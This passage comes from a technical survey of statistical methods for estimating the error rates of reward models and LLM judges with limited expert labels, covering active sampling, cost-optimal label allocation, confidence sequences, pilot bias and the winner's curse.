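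Finer predictions make more room for selection. Suppose the judge also reports calibrated probabilities, which divide the same 1,500 errors as follows:

| Predicted chance of error | Pairs | Chance of an expert label | Expected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 0.9% | 54 |
| 17% | 2,000 | 3.4% | 68 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 4.2% | 42 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 3.6% | 36 |

A pair with an 80% chance of error is less likely to go to an expert than one with a 30% chance, because its outcome is easier to predict. An auditor who wants to find errors would favor the 80% pair. With these predictions, 200 labels spread uniformly are equivalent to 358 random labels without a judge, and the square-root rule raises this to 524.

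Selection helps more when the uncertainty is spread more unevenly. Compared with uniform sampling using the same predictions, the rule multiplies the effective sample size by one plus the squared coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the square roots. Halving the number of labels would require the standard deviation of the roots to equal their mean. Four strata with Neyman quotas would do just as well in this table. Individual probabilities are more useful when the score is continuous or when several signals combine into one prediction.

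The square root is easy to leave out in practice. For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès predict the more likely answer and select each item with probability proportional to the chance that this answer is wrong, without taking the root. In the example, the judge's raw verdict is wrong on 45% of disagreement pairs and 5% of agreement pairs. Without the root, a disagreement pair is nine times as likely to be selected as an agreement pair, and 200 labels are as informative as 196 chosen uniformly at random. With the root, it is three times as likely, and 200 labels are as informative as 260. Zrnic and Candès also mix their probabilities with uniform ones, which reduces the effect of omitting the root.

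### Savings on surveys, incomes and proteins

Zrnic and Candès tested active inference on already labeled data, revealing only the selected labels. They compared how many labels each method needed for a 90% interval of the same width.

| Quantity estimated | Labels saved against human or laboratory labels alone | Labels saved against PPI with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
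| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relation of income to age | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | over 75% | 20–25% |

Most of the saving in the first row comes from the predictions. If active inference needs 15% of the labels, and that is a quarter fewer than PPI needs, then PPI needs about 20% and saves about 80% on its own. The gain is probably larger for incomes because errors in predicting an income vary much more in size than errors in predicting a yes-or-no answer.

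An auditor should expect less from 200 labels. The survey model was trained on half of the full dataset, and background such as party affiliation predicts approval of a politician much better than the judge in the example predicts errors. When Zrnic and Candès trained the model on only ten labelled responses, active selection did worse than PPI with uniform sampling. Retraining it after every 100 new responses fixed this, and active selection then needed about 30% fewer labels than PPI for Biden and 35% fewer for Trump. A budget of 200 labels would allow one such update before it was used up.

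### When cheap labels also cost money

The rule so far takes the number of cheap labels as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) also choose this number in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*. Let $c_g$ be the price of a cheap label, $c_h$ the price of an expert label, $V$ the variance of the experts' verdicts, and $M$ the average squared gap between verdict and prediction. Every item gets a cheap label, and some also get an expert label.

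Their first proposition gives the best share when it has to be the same for every item:

$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{M}{V-M}} \quad\text{if } M < \frac{c_h}{c_h+c_g}\,V, \qquad \pi = 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

Experts should label a larger share of the items when cheap labels cost more or are less accurate. If the average squared gap between the predictions and the expert verdicts is nearly as large as the variance of the verdicts, using the predictions makes the estimate less precise, and the whole budget should go to experts.

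The second proposition lets the share depend on the item. With $u(x)$ for the expected squared gap of an item, the best policy is the square-root rule with a cap:

$$\pi(x) = \min\left(\gamma\sqrt{u(x)},\,1\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{c_g/c_h + P(u>\tau^2)}{V - E\left[u\,\mathbf{1}\{u\le\tau^2\}\right]}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold above which every item goes to an expert, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for items below it and 0 for the rest. If the formula gives a $\gamma$ above $1/\tau$, or its denominator isn't positive, $\gamma$ is set to $1/\tau$ instead. No formula gives the best threshold, but a computer can search a grid of values for the one with the lowest product of cost and variance.

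Suppose a cheap label costs 5 cents and an expert label 50 dollars, so that $c_g/c_h$ is 0.001. With the two calibrated predictions of 55% and 5%, $M$ is 0.0875 and $V$ is 0.1275. The first proposition gives

$$\pi = \sqrt{0.001 \times \frac{0.0875}{0.04}} \approx 0.047$$

so experts should label about 4.7% of the items. Under the second proposition no item reaches the cap, and experts should label 7.9% of disagreement pairs and 3.4% of agreement pairs, or 4.3% overall.

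With 10,000 dollars, experts alone could label 200 pairs, for a standard error of 2.5 points. The item-dependent policy would buy about 4,500 cheap labels and 196 expert labels, for a standard error of 1.98 points on future data of the same kind. Running the judge on all 10,000 pairs would leave money for 190 expert labels and give 2.00 points, so at these prices the exact share of pairs that get a cheap label has little effect on the standard error.

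Calibration matters much more. If the auditor uses the judge's raw verdicts as predictions, $M$ is 0.13, slightly more than $V$, so under the first proposition the auditor should pay for an expert every time. The same judge is worth using once the auditor replaces its "yes" with 55% and its "no" with 5%. Poor calibration does less harm under the second proposition. Even with raw verdicts, the auditor sends experts every disagreement pair and 34% of the agreement pairs, for a standard error of 2.2 points.

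Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the policies by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The expensive rater was the majority verdict of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to imitate it on comparisons of other models. Those comparisons also provided the inputs to the formulas. To reach a typical error of 5 points, the active policy needed about 40% of the budget required with the expensive rater alone. In a second test, which used only the comparisons that were easiest and hardest for Gemma, it needed about 50%.

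These results are weak evidence about human experts, because both raters were language models and one had learned from the other. When humans labeled whether a document supported a system's answer, the policies still did better than human labels alone, but choosing items individually was little better than labeling a fixed share of them. The cheap rater was fairly accurate, but its estimated uncertainty varied little from item to item. In several tests, a policy that knew the true gaps between the two raters' ratings would have done much better, so the weakness was in the uncertainty estimates.

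An auditor with no earlier data must also estimate $V$, $M$ and $u(x)$ from expert labels, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the cold-start problem. When they had no related dataset, they sent the first 200 items to the expensive rater to estimate these quantities and calibrate the predictions. In the medical example, that would use the whole budget. The 200 labels would still enter the final estimate, but no money would remain to apply the policy they were meant to set. Labels from an earlier audit of similar material would solve the problem better than a large pilot.

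### Confident predictions that are wrong

The square-root rule gives a pair almost no chance of selection when its prediction looks certain. If the prediction is wrong and the pair is selected anyway, its large gap gets a very large weight. This happens with the overconfident judge described earlier, which was 99.9% sure wherever it agreed with the reward model and undecided elsewhere. An agreement pair has a 0.5% chance of selection, so each error that experts find among these pairs represents 198 pairs and moves the estimate by 2 points. As a result, the 200 labels are worth only 149.

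Mixing the probabilities with uniform ones limits the damage. Let $\rho$ be the share of the uniform probability in the mixture:

| Uniform share $\rho$ | Expected labels (disagreement / agreement) | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 / 40 | 2.9 points | 149 |
| 0.25 | 130 / 70 | 2.3 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 100 / 100 | 2.0 | 304 |
| 0.75 | 70 / 130 | 2.0 | 328 |
| 1 | 40 / 160 | 2.1 | 284 |

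The best mixture outperforms the two extremes in the table because the judge correctly ranks pairs by uncertainty and misestimates only the size of the differences.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose $\rho$ from data. They estimate each item's squared gap, $\hat e_i^2$, from a pilot or older labels, and look for the mixture with the lowest predicted variance. They recommend a geometric mixture because it did best in their tests. This mixture multiplies powers of the two probabilities and rescales the result to fit the budget.

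This search fails if the selection probabilities came from the same estimates. By those estimates the original probabilities are already optimal, so the search always returns $\rho = 0$. Li and colleagues therefore allow the estimates to be wrong by a vector of errors $\epsilon$ of limited total size $c$, and choose the mixture that does best in the worst case:

$$\rho_{\text{robust}} = \arg\min_{\rho}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le c}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat e_i^2+\epsilon_i}{\pi_i^{(\rho)}}$$

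A larger $c$ pushes the design toward uniform sampling. The paper sets $c$ by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-out labels, but notes that a poor choice can leave the design too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

In a synthetic test with 7,000 items and 1,400 labels, the estimated errors were too small in one region (0.5 instead of about 1) and too large elsewhere (2.5 instead of about 2). The 1,400 labels were worth 1,213 uniformly sampled labels under ordinary active selection, a loss of 13.3%, and 1,491 under the robust version, a gain of 6.5%. Restricting the worst case to the region with underestimated errors raised the robust version's figure only to 1,495.

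Tests on real data gave similar results. On the election survey, ordinary active selection did worse than uniform sampling when the pilot provided little data for estimating the errors, and better as the pilot grew. Averaged over 500 trials, the robust version was never worse than either, and its share of uniform sampling fell as the estimates improved. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o's stated confidence to select texts for human annotation of political bias, politeness and misinformation. Selecting directly by confidence often gave wide intervals, and the robust version again did at least about as well as both alternatives.

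The theorem behind the method guarantees that the robust estimate is at least as precise as both uniform and ordinary active sampling, but only asymptotically. The chosen $\rho$ must approach the best one as the data grow, and an auditor with 200 labels, some of them used for a pilot, can't rely on that. A fixed mixture with $\rho = 0.5$, which Zrnic and Candès use by default for items that arrive one at a time, has a weaker guarantee that holds at any sample size. Its variance is at most about twice that of uniform sampling with the same predictions, the same bound as for the minimum of one half described earlier.

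### Replacing the weights with a model

The surrogate estimators of Kossen and colleagues, described earlier, avoid large weights by averaging a second model's predictions. When new labels improve the model, its predictions change for the whole pool, including items similar to those labelled earlier. A wrong label also distorts the estimate less, because the model can smooth over it, whereas a weighted estimate counts it at full weight.

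In one experiment, Kossen and colleagues had a pool of 2,000 images and a budget of 50 labels. They trained the surrogate model on 40,000 images of the same kind and did not update it afterward. Its average prediction used none of the 50 labels but was more accurate than a weighted estimate that used them. This result depended on the training and test images being alike. For the classifier trained without any sevens, a surrogate that was not retrained did poorly at every budget.

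In the medical example, the simplest surrogate is the observed error rate in each of the two groups. Averaging these rates over the pool gives the post-stratified estimate of about 15%, which has a valid interval. A more flexible surrogate could also use the text of the answers, but if it missed the same errors as the judge, nothing would correct the estimate. The Zrnic and Candès estimator is safer in this respect because every pair has some chance of getting an expert label.

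### Routing pairs among several judges

A company may have both a small, cheap judge and a larger one that consults medical references. MultiPPI, described earlier, sets how much of the budget each rater gets. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, decide for each item which raters to ask. They use the same estimator as active inference, with a weighted combination of the chosen raters as the prediction. For each item and each possible set of raters $I$, they compute

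$$\frac{r_I}{N}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_I}-1\right) + \mu\,c_I + \mu\,c_h\,\pi_I$$

where $r_I$ is the expected squared gap with those raters, $c_I$ their price, $\pi_I$ the resulting chance of an expert label and $\mu$ the value of a dollar in units of variance. The set with the lowest total wins. The expensive judge therefore sees an item only if it is likely to reduce the uncertainty enough to justify its price.

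Brawand and colleagues compared 15 methods in 47 combinations of dataset, prices and budget, each with two cheap raters. Their own method gave intervals about 20% narrower on average than gold-standard labels alone at the same total cost, which corresponds to needing about 36% fewer labels for the same width. Ordinary active inference with the more expensive of the two raters narrowed the intervals by 13%, and PPI++ with that rater by 8%. Coverage averaged 91%, against a target of 90%.

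That saving does not count the separate labelled set that Brawand and colleagues used to fit the rater weights and uncertainty models. The gain from routing also depends on the raters' prices. In one test on bank marketing data, the method sent at least 90% of items to the cheap rater alone, and its intervals were only 1.7% narrower than with the better single rater. For a one-off audit with 200 labels, a single judge is probably enough.

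### Selecting labels to correct a judge

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses selected human labels to improve a judge's verdicts rather than to measure an error rate. It starts with the judge's verdicts on pairs of answers, a few of which people have checked. A model learns to predict which verdicts people would agree with, and a second step spreads the evidence from checked comparisons to similar uncertain ones. People then check the comparisons that remain uncertain, and the cycle repeats.

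On 2,949 coding comparisons, GPT-5.4 agreed with human preferences 63.9% of the time. *AURA* raised this to 67.2% with about 101 human labels, while four standard classifiers trained on 590 labels all made the verdicts worse. With about 279 labels, *AURA* raised the agreement of a weaker judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 53.7% to 77.7%.

Active selection contributed only a little to *AURA*'s gain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the gain was 3.33 points when *AURA* actively selected the comparisons for human review and 2.80 points when it selected them at random. Without the step that spreads evidence, agreement fell more than 10 points below that of the original verdicts.

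*AURA* does not weight its human labels by selection probability, so the share of errors among the checked comparisons is biased, as it would be in any targeted sample. It also does not give an interval for an error rate. An auditor could still use the corrected verdicts as predictions in PPI, together with expert labels from a separate random sample.

### Rank correlations and comparisons between groups

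The square-root rule above is optimal for estimating an average, but other quantities require different selection probabilities. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) studies ratios and differences between groups. Suppose the auditor wants to compare the reward model's error rate on paediatric questions, which make up a tenth of the pool, with its error rate on the rest. A paediatric pair should then be nine times as likely to be selected as an equally uncertain pair from the rest, because it represents a larger share of its group. If both groups are equally uncertain, half of the labels go to paediatrics, compared with a tenth under the rule for the overall average.

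OPAL also doesn't require the chance of selection to be proportional to the uncertainty score. It learns a smooth curve from score to probability by minimizing the estimated variance, which helps when the score is on the wrong scale. Ma and Candès tested it on chest X-rays, comparing the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below 40. The effective sample size was nearly three times the number of labels, but experts labelled 10% to 20% of all the images, compared with 2% of the pool in the medical example.

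Rank correlations such as Kendall's tau are harder to estimate because they depend on pairs of outputs. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) extend the estimator to such statistics in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*. They calculate the correlation from predicted ratings for all outputs, then correct it using the pairs in which experts have rated both. If each output has a 2% chance of an expert rating, such a pair has a weight of 2,500. To limit the effect of these large weights, they divide by the sum of the weights, as in Hájek's version, and give the uniform probability a 30% share of the mixture.

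They also prove that selection here should depend on how much a prediction error would change an output's average comparison with the others, rather than on the size of the error. Suppose the judge predicts a rating of 6 where an expert would give 7. If hundreds of other outputs have ratings between 6 and 7, the mistake changes the order of hundreds of pairs, so the output should have a high chance of getting an expert rating. If no other output falls in that range, the mistake doesn't change the ranking.

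## Pilot labels, early stopping and reuse of an audit set

An auditor without earlier data for setting quotas or selection probabilities can start with a pilot, a first batch of expert labels used to help decide how to spend the rest of the budget. But pooling the pilot with the later labels in a plain average gives a biased result.

### When early labels decide how many follow

Suppose a stratum has a true error rate of 10%. The auditor takes five pilot labels, stops if none of them shows an error, and otherwise takes 45 more. The pilot contains no errors with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, and the estimate is then zero. In the other 41% of cases, the pilot contains 1.2 errors on average and the next 45 labels contain 4.5, so the pooled error rate averages 11.4%. The expected estimate is

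$$0.59 \times 0\% + 0.41 \times 11.4\% \approx 4.7\%$$

which is less than half the true rate. Neither batch is biased by itself. The bias arises because the pilot's weight depends on its result. A clean pilot makes up the whole estimate, while a pilot with errors makes up only a tenth of it. Later labels therefore dilute pilots that were too high but never correct those that were too low.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves this for any distribution. The pooled average is too low if a higher first average leads to a larger second batch, and too high if it leads to a smaller one. An auditor who takes extra labels only from strata that look clean will therefore overestimate their error rates.

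The bias also appears when several strata compete for labels. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that a procedure that favours groups with high averages so far usually underestimates every group, including the highest. In their smallest example, two groups get one label each and a third label goes to the group with the higher result. With the error rates of the example's two strata, 55% and 5%, the estimate for the second stratum would average 3.9% instead of 5%.

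Neyman quotas have this effect because they give more labels to strata with higher estimated standard deviations, which rise with the observed error rate up to 50%. Suppose the auditor in the example takes 20 pilot labels from each stratum and then sets Neyman quotas for all 200. The 20 agreement labels have a 36% chance of containing no errors, and if they contain none, that stratum gets no further labels. The stratified mean averages about 13.8% instead of 15%.

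### Keeping the pilot in the estimate

One remedy is to fix the weight of the pilot's estimate before drawing the pilot sample. For example, the pilot's estimate could count for 20% and the second batch's for 80%, whatever quotas the auditor chooses for the second batch. The combined estimate is unbiased because both estimates are. Every stratum must get some labels in the second batch, even if the pilot found no errors there.

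The auditor can also count the actual errors among the 40 pilot pairs and use only the second batch to estimate the error rate of the other 9,960. This method is also unbiased, but it leaves the pilot labels out of the estimate for the other pairs. If each stratum gets at least half of its proportional share of the second batch, the standard error in the example is about 2.3 points with this method and 2.0 with fixed weights. Proportional quotas without a pilot give 2.1, so a pilot is hardly worthwhile here.

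A third remedy is to let the selection probabilities change after every label, as long as they are set before each draw and used in the estimate. The sequential weights of Farquhar and colleagues, described earlier, work this way.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) adds a rule for audits that collect labels in two waves and also use predictions. Predictions for the pilot items must not use second-wave labels, because the pilot results influenced which items received labels in the second wave. The paper's simulations also suggest that a pilot is worthwhile only in large audits. With 20,000 items, the two-wave design had a variance 7.6% above the best possible, practically the same as uniform sampling at 7.7%. With 500,000 items, the two-wave design's excess fell to 1.8%.

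### Stopping when the interval looks good

Early labels can also decide when the audit ends. Suppose the company's limit for the error rate is 10% and the true rate is exactly 10%. The auditor calculates an ordinary 95% interval after every 20 labels, up to ten times, and stops as soon as the interval excludes 10%. Each check has roughly a 5% chance of excluding the true rate by accident, so the chance that this happens at least once in ten checks is higher than 5%. The 95% guarantee applies to a single sample size chosen in advance.

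Medical statisticians worked out the size of this effect for clinical trials. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts that McPherson put the risk of a false finding at nearly 20% after ten checks. His correction was to use a threshold of 1.07% at each check instead of 5%, which widens an interval from 1.96 to 2.55 standard errors on either side. With 200 labels and an error rate of 15%, the margin grows from 4.9 to 6.4 percentage points. The auditor has to write the number and timing of the checks into the plan beforehand, as McPherson also recommended.

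More frequent checks make an ordinary 95% interval more likely to miss the true value at least once. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 items, with a check after every item. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits.

### Confidence sequences

An auditor who wants to check at any time needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value together with a stated probability. If $C_n$ is the interval after $n$ labels and $\theta$ the true error rate, a 95% confidence sequence satisfies

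$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for all } n \ge 1) \ge 0.95$$

With a confidence sequence, the auditor can stop for any reason, including one suggested by the data, or continue past the planned end. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

The simplest construction divides the 5% risk among all possible checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing claims about the inner workings of neural networks, gives the check after $n$ labels a risk of $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. These risks add up to $\delta$ because the sum of $1/n^2$ is $\pi^2/6$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of

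$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

With $\delta$ = 5% and 200 labels, the margin is 19 points, about four times the ordinary interval's margin. Much of the allowed risk of error goes to the first few checks, when no auditor would stop.

A better construction accumulates evidence against each possible error rate. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the general form, and a simple version for $k$ errors in $n$ independent labels uses the ratio

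$$M_n(p) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{p^k(1-p)^{n-k}}$$

The denominator is the probability of the observed labels if the error rate is $p$, and the numerator is their average probability over all error rates. If $p$ is the true rate, $M_n(p)$ starts at 1 and behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The interval therefore contains every $p$ for which $M_n(p)$ is below 20. With 30 errors in 200 labels, it runs from 7.8% to 24.8%, a width of 17 percentage points, compared with 10 for Wilson's interval.

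*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) adapts the approach to fixed pools. In its example, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones, and 61 draws are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls are green.

Howard and colleagues found that a good confidence sequence can stay less than twice as wide as an ordinary confidence interval over a very large range of sample sizes. A November 2026 simulation in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined three simulated judges with about 2,000 human labels. The confidence sequence ended 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 for an interval calculated once at the end.

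The method uses only earlier labels to set each item's chance of human review. On Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels to narrow its confidence sequence to a width of 10 points, 21% fewer than the best competing confidence sequence. But a simple random sample with a size fixed in advance needs at most 384 labels for an interval of that width, and it doesn't require a judge.

So a confidence sequence saves labels only when it lets the auditor stop early. If the reward model's true error rate were 30%, the ratio above would typically rule out 10% after about 30 labels. At the 15% in the example, it would take about 500 labels, far more than the budget. An auditor who expects to use all 200 labels should wait until the end and calculate one ordinary interval.

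### An expert audit that can stop at any time

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, October 2026) combines a confidence sequence with targeted expert labels. The researchers tested their method, ATLAS, on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, each with a species label that an expert could check. Such records help determine payments to landowners for protecting nature.

ATLAS groups the records by species label and camera station. Before each expert check, a model trained on the earlier checks predicts the error rate $\hat e_g$ in every group. The computer then sets each group's selection probability $\pi_g$, which rises with the number of unchecked records $M_g$ and with the uncertainty of the prediction. It reserves some probability for uniform sampling, draws a group $G$, and picks one of its unchecked records at random. If $E$ is the number of errors found so far and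 $y$ is 1 when the new record is wrong, the check gives the estimate

$$Z = \frac{1}{N}\left[E + \sum_g M_g\,\hat e_g + \frac{M_G}{\pi_G}\,(y-\hat e_G)\right]$$

In each $Z$, checked records contribute only their own errors, the model predicts the errors in the unchecked records, and the last term corrects those predictions. Each $Z$ is unbiased given everything before it, even if the predictions are poor. A confidence sequence built from these values therefore remains valid whenever the auditor stops.

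Lin and colleagues counted the expert checks needed for a margin of 2 points at 95.5% confidence. The table gives medians over 100 simulated audits, except in the last column, which is a calculation.

| Data | ATLAS, targeted | ATLAS, random | Older confidence sequence | Ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife | 603 | 814 | 4,021 | 1,481 |
| CIFAR-10N (images) | 790 | 980 | 4,035 | 1,434 |
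| ReImageNet (images) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 | 748 |
| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 281 | 293 | 435 | 119 |

Targeting saved 26% of the checks on the wildlife records but only 4% on CleanCoNLL. Most of the improvement over the older method came without targeting. On the first two datasets, ATLAS even needed fewer checks than the ordinary interval, which uses no predictions but is given the true variance and assumes a single look at the end.

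Targeting helped more when some errors mattered more than others. In the wildlife data, labelling cattle as a lion adds a rare species to the count. The diversity score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after experts corrected them. For this score and four others that depend on the kind of error, targeting needed 36% to 71% fewer checks than random selection. An audit that weights dangerous medical errors heavily might also benefit from targeting.

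The researchers also tried a Bayesian version, which needed only about 250 checks for the diversity score. In 96 of 100 audits, its interval contained the true score when the audit stopped, but its intervals contained the score throughout the audit in only 71, so this version doesn't offer the protection of a confidence sequence.

All these audits replayed data that people had already checked. Lin and colleagues treat the expert labels as correct and expect little gain from targeting where groups are similar. Even the 603 checks on the wildlife records are three times the budget in the medical example.

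### Choosing the best of several reward models

A confidence sequence remains valid whenever the auditor decides to stop, but it does not correct for choosing which result to report. Suppose a company tests ten reward models that all have a true error rate of 15%, each on its own random sample of 200 pairs. The lowest of ten independent estimates lies on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value. This bias, called the winner's curse, makes the model with the lowest estimate appear to have an error rate of about 11%, although it is no better than the others.

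If the company tests all ten models on the same 200 pairs, an unusually hard sample raises all ten estimates together. This shared error can't help one model beat another, so it doesn't contribute to the winner's curse. With a correlation of $r$ between the models' errors, the winner's error rate looks too low by about

$$1.54 \times SE \times \sqrt{1-r}$$

At a correlation of 0.44, the average Kohli found among judges, this is 2.9 points, and the winner appears to have an error rate of about 12%. The shared error remains, however. It has a standard error of 1.7 points and affects all ten models equally.

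Repeated selection on the same items can make the distortion much larger. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds. Each round kept the best of four rewrites if it beat the current version on a small test set. The final test score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate items when the test set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, so many of the apparent improvements were luck.

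Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not give better results over whole runs. Hu and Tang point out that a statistical test's guarantee holds for one fixed candidate on fresh items, and that picking the best candidate first or reusing the items removes that guarantee. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average bias in measured progress, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

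In the reward-model example, an estimate from 100 fresh labels for the winner would have a standard error of 3.6 points. Its typical error is about as large as that of the biased estimate from the shared 200 pairs. But it is as likely to be too high as too low, and its interval is valid.

### Labels used for repair

Expert labels also stop giving a valid estimate of a reward model's error rate once developers use them to improve it. Suppose a random audit finds 30 errors in 200 pairs, and the company trains the reward model on those pairs until it gets all of them right. In the worst case, the model memorises the 30 corrections and learns nothing else. If the pool of 10,000 pairs had 1,500 errors before training, it still has 1,470, a rate of 14.7%. A second test on the same 200 pairs would find no errors, and the rule of three would wrongly put the error rate below 1.5%.

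The training may have helped on other pairs too, but measuring that would require new labels. The company could instead divide the 200 labels at random before anyone sees them, using 100 for repair and 100 for measurement. The second half would remain valid for a single test of the repaired model. If the developers keep adjusting the model until the test result looks good, they are using the measurement set for training.

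An expert's preference between two answers doesn't depend on any reward model, so auditors can reuse the 200 verdicts to score a later reward model on the same pool, as long as nobody used them to train, tune or choose that model.

### Old labels and new outputs

The pool itself usually changes, because a language model trained with a new reward model writes different answers. If the judge's sensitivity or specificity changes with them, a Rogan-Gladen correction based on old labels goes wrong, and Ameur and colleagues derive by how much. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the old sensitivity and specificity, $q_1'$ and $q_0'$ the new ones, and $\theta$ the true rate, the bias in large samples is

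$$\frac{\theta\,(q_1'-q_1) + (1-\theta)(q_0-q_0')}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose the new medical answers are longer and the judge's sensitivity falls from 73% to 50%, while its specificity and the reward model's error rate stay the same. The corrected estimate is then 9.4% instead of 15%, a bias of −5.6 points.

Changes of this size are plausible. In an earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite, three judges assessed AI agents' work on web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. The analysis doesn't establish that length alone caused the drop.

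Their November 2026 simulations compared old calibration labels with a fresh random audit. They sorted agents' task records into 48 types by length, kind of task and use of tools, and let the judge's accuracy differ between types. The first method used the old labels to estimate a separate correction for each type, with a general correction where labels were scarce. Its average error was 18.8 percentage points with 600 old labels and 7.7 points with 4,800. The second method had people label a random 12% of the new records and used those labels to correct predictions for the rest. Its average error was 1.8 to 2.0 points.

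The old labels did badly mainly because they covered the wrong records. With 600 old labels, the types that had at least five successes and five failures made up only 21% of the new records. Even with 4,800, the share was only 81%.

A second simulation used the judge's exact average sensitivity and specificity in the correction, which removed sampling error from the calibration. The corrected estimates for four agents were still wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points, and their 95% intervals covered the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

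These results come from partly synthetic data in which the judge's accuracy varied by design, so they show how badly reuse can fail but not how often it does. The paper doesn't report the number of new records, so readers can't tell whether labelling 12% of them took more or fewer labels than the 600 old ones. In the example pool, 12% would be 1,200 pairs, but combining just 200 random labels with the judge's verdicts by PPI++ would give an estimate that is off by only about 1.7 points on average.

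Old audits can still help if there are many of them. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to learn how much a predictor's bias varies, instead of assuming it is constant. Suppose many earlier audits show that the judge overstates error rates by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between reward models. The auditor then measures the judge's bias on the new reward model using 200 fresh labels, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Weighting the two sources by their precision gives the new measurement a weight of 39% and the final estimate a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for PPI++.

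Ling and colleagues tested the method on 298 comparisons between chatbots, with a reward model as the predictor. Intervals based on the reward model alone missed the true human preference rate 65% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. When the method modeled the spread of biases as a bell curve, its intervals missed 11% of the time and were about 25% narrower than those from human labels alone. A more flexible curve made the intervals narrower still but raised the miss rate to 15%. The guarantee covers the average over many comparisons, so the interval for a single reward model with an unusual bias could still be misleading.

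## The methods compared at equal budget

The savings described so far are hard to compare because each team used its own data and baseline. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested stratified samples, corrected estimates, unequal quotas, pilots and active selection on the same pools, with the same automatic scores and budgets of human labels.

### The pools and the reference design

Three of the datasets contain human preferences between two answers: 648 pairs from AlpacaFarm, 2,870 from Chatbot Arena and 2,017 from HelpSteer3. The target is the average preference for one designated answer in each pair. Two open-weight language models, one from Mistral and one from Qwen, served as judges and scored every pair. Chatbot Arena also has a second target, the difference between GPT-4's results against two groups of opponents, making eight combinations of target and judge. The fourth dataset covers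 the 19 question-answering systems described earlier, and its target is the share of a system's 1,000 answers that the cited evidence supports.

People had already labelled every item. Liu and colleagues hid these labels and revealed only those for items a method selected, so they could compare each estimate with the true value for the full pool. Pilot labels counted toward the budget. The main budget was a quarter of the pool, or 162 labels for AlpacaFarm and 250 for each question-answering system.

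The reference design sorts the items by score into ten strata, or ten within each task or opponent group if the dataset has them. It samples each stratum in proportion to its size and reports the stratified mean, without a pilot or a correction. The table shows how the mean squared error changed when Liu and colleagues replaced or extended this design.

| Design | Eight preference combinations | 19 question-answering systems |
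|---|---|---|
| No score strata | 7% to 62% higher | about 1.5 to 3 times as high |
| Best possible linear correction | 1.0% to 3.5% lower | 1.5% to 5.3% lower |
| Correction fitted to the sample | 0.1% to 0.5% higher | 2.5% lower to 0.4% higher |
| Confidence-based quotas | 7% lower to 4% higher | 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher |
| Quotas learned from a pilot, all labels pooled | unchanged to 60% higher | 48% lower to 97% higher |
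| Active inference | 1% lower to 25% higher | 27% lower to 65% higher |
| Robust active inference | 6% to 32% higher | 17% lower to 35% higher |

### Stratification and correction use the same information

Score strata gave the most dependable gain. In the medical example, leaving them out raised the variance by 46%, an increase within the range for the preference data.

After stratification, a correction could reduce the error only slightly further. Even the best linear correction for each stratum, which Liu and colleagues calculated from all the human labels, lowered the error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. An auditor has to estimate the correction from the sample, which eliminated most of this gain.

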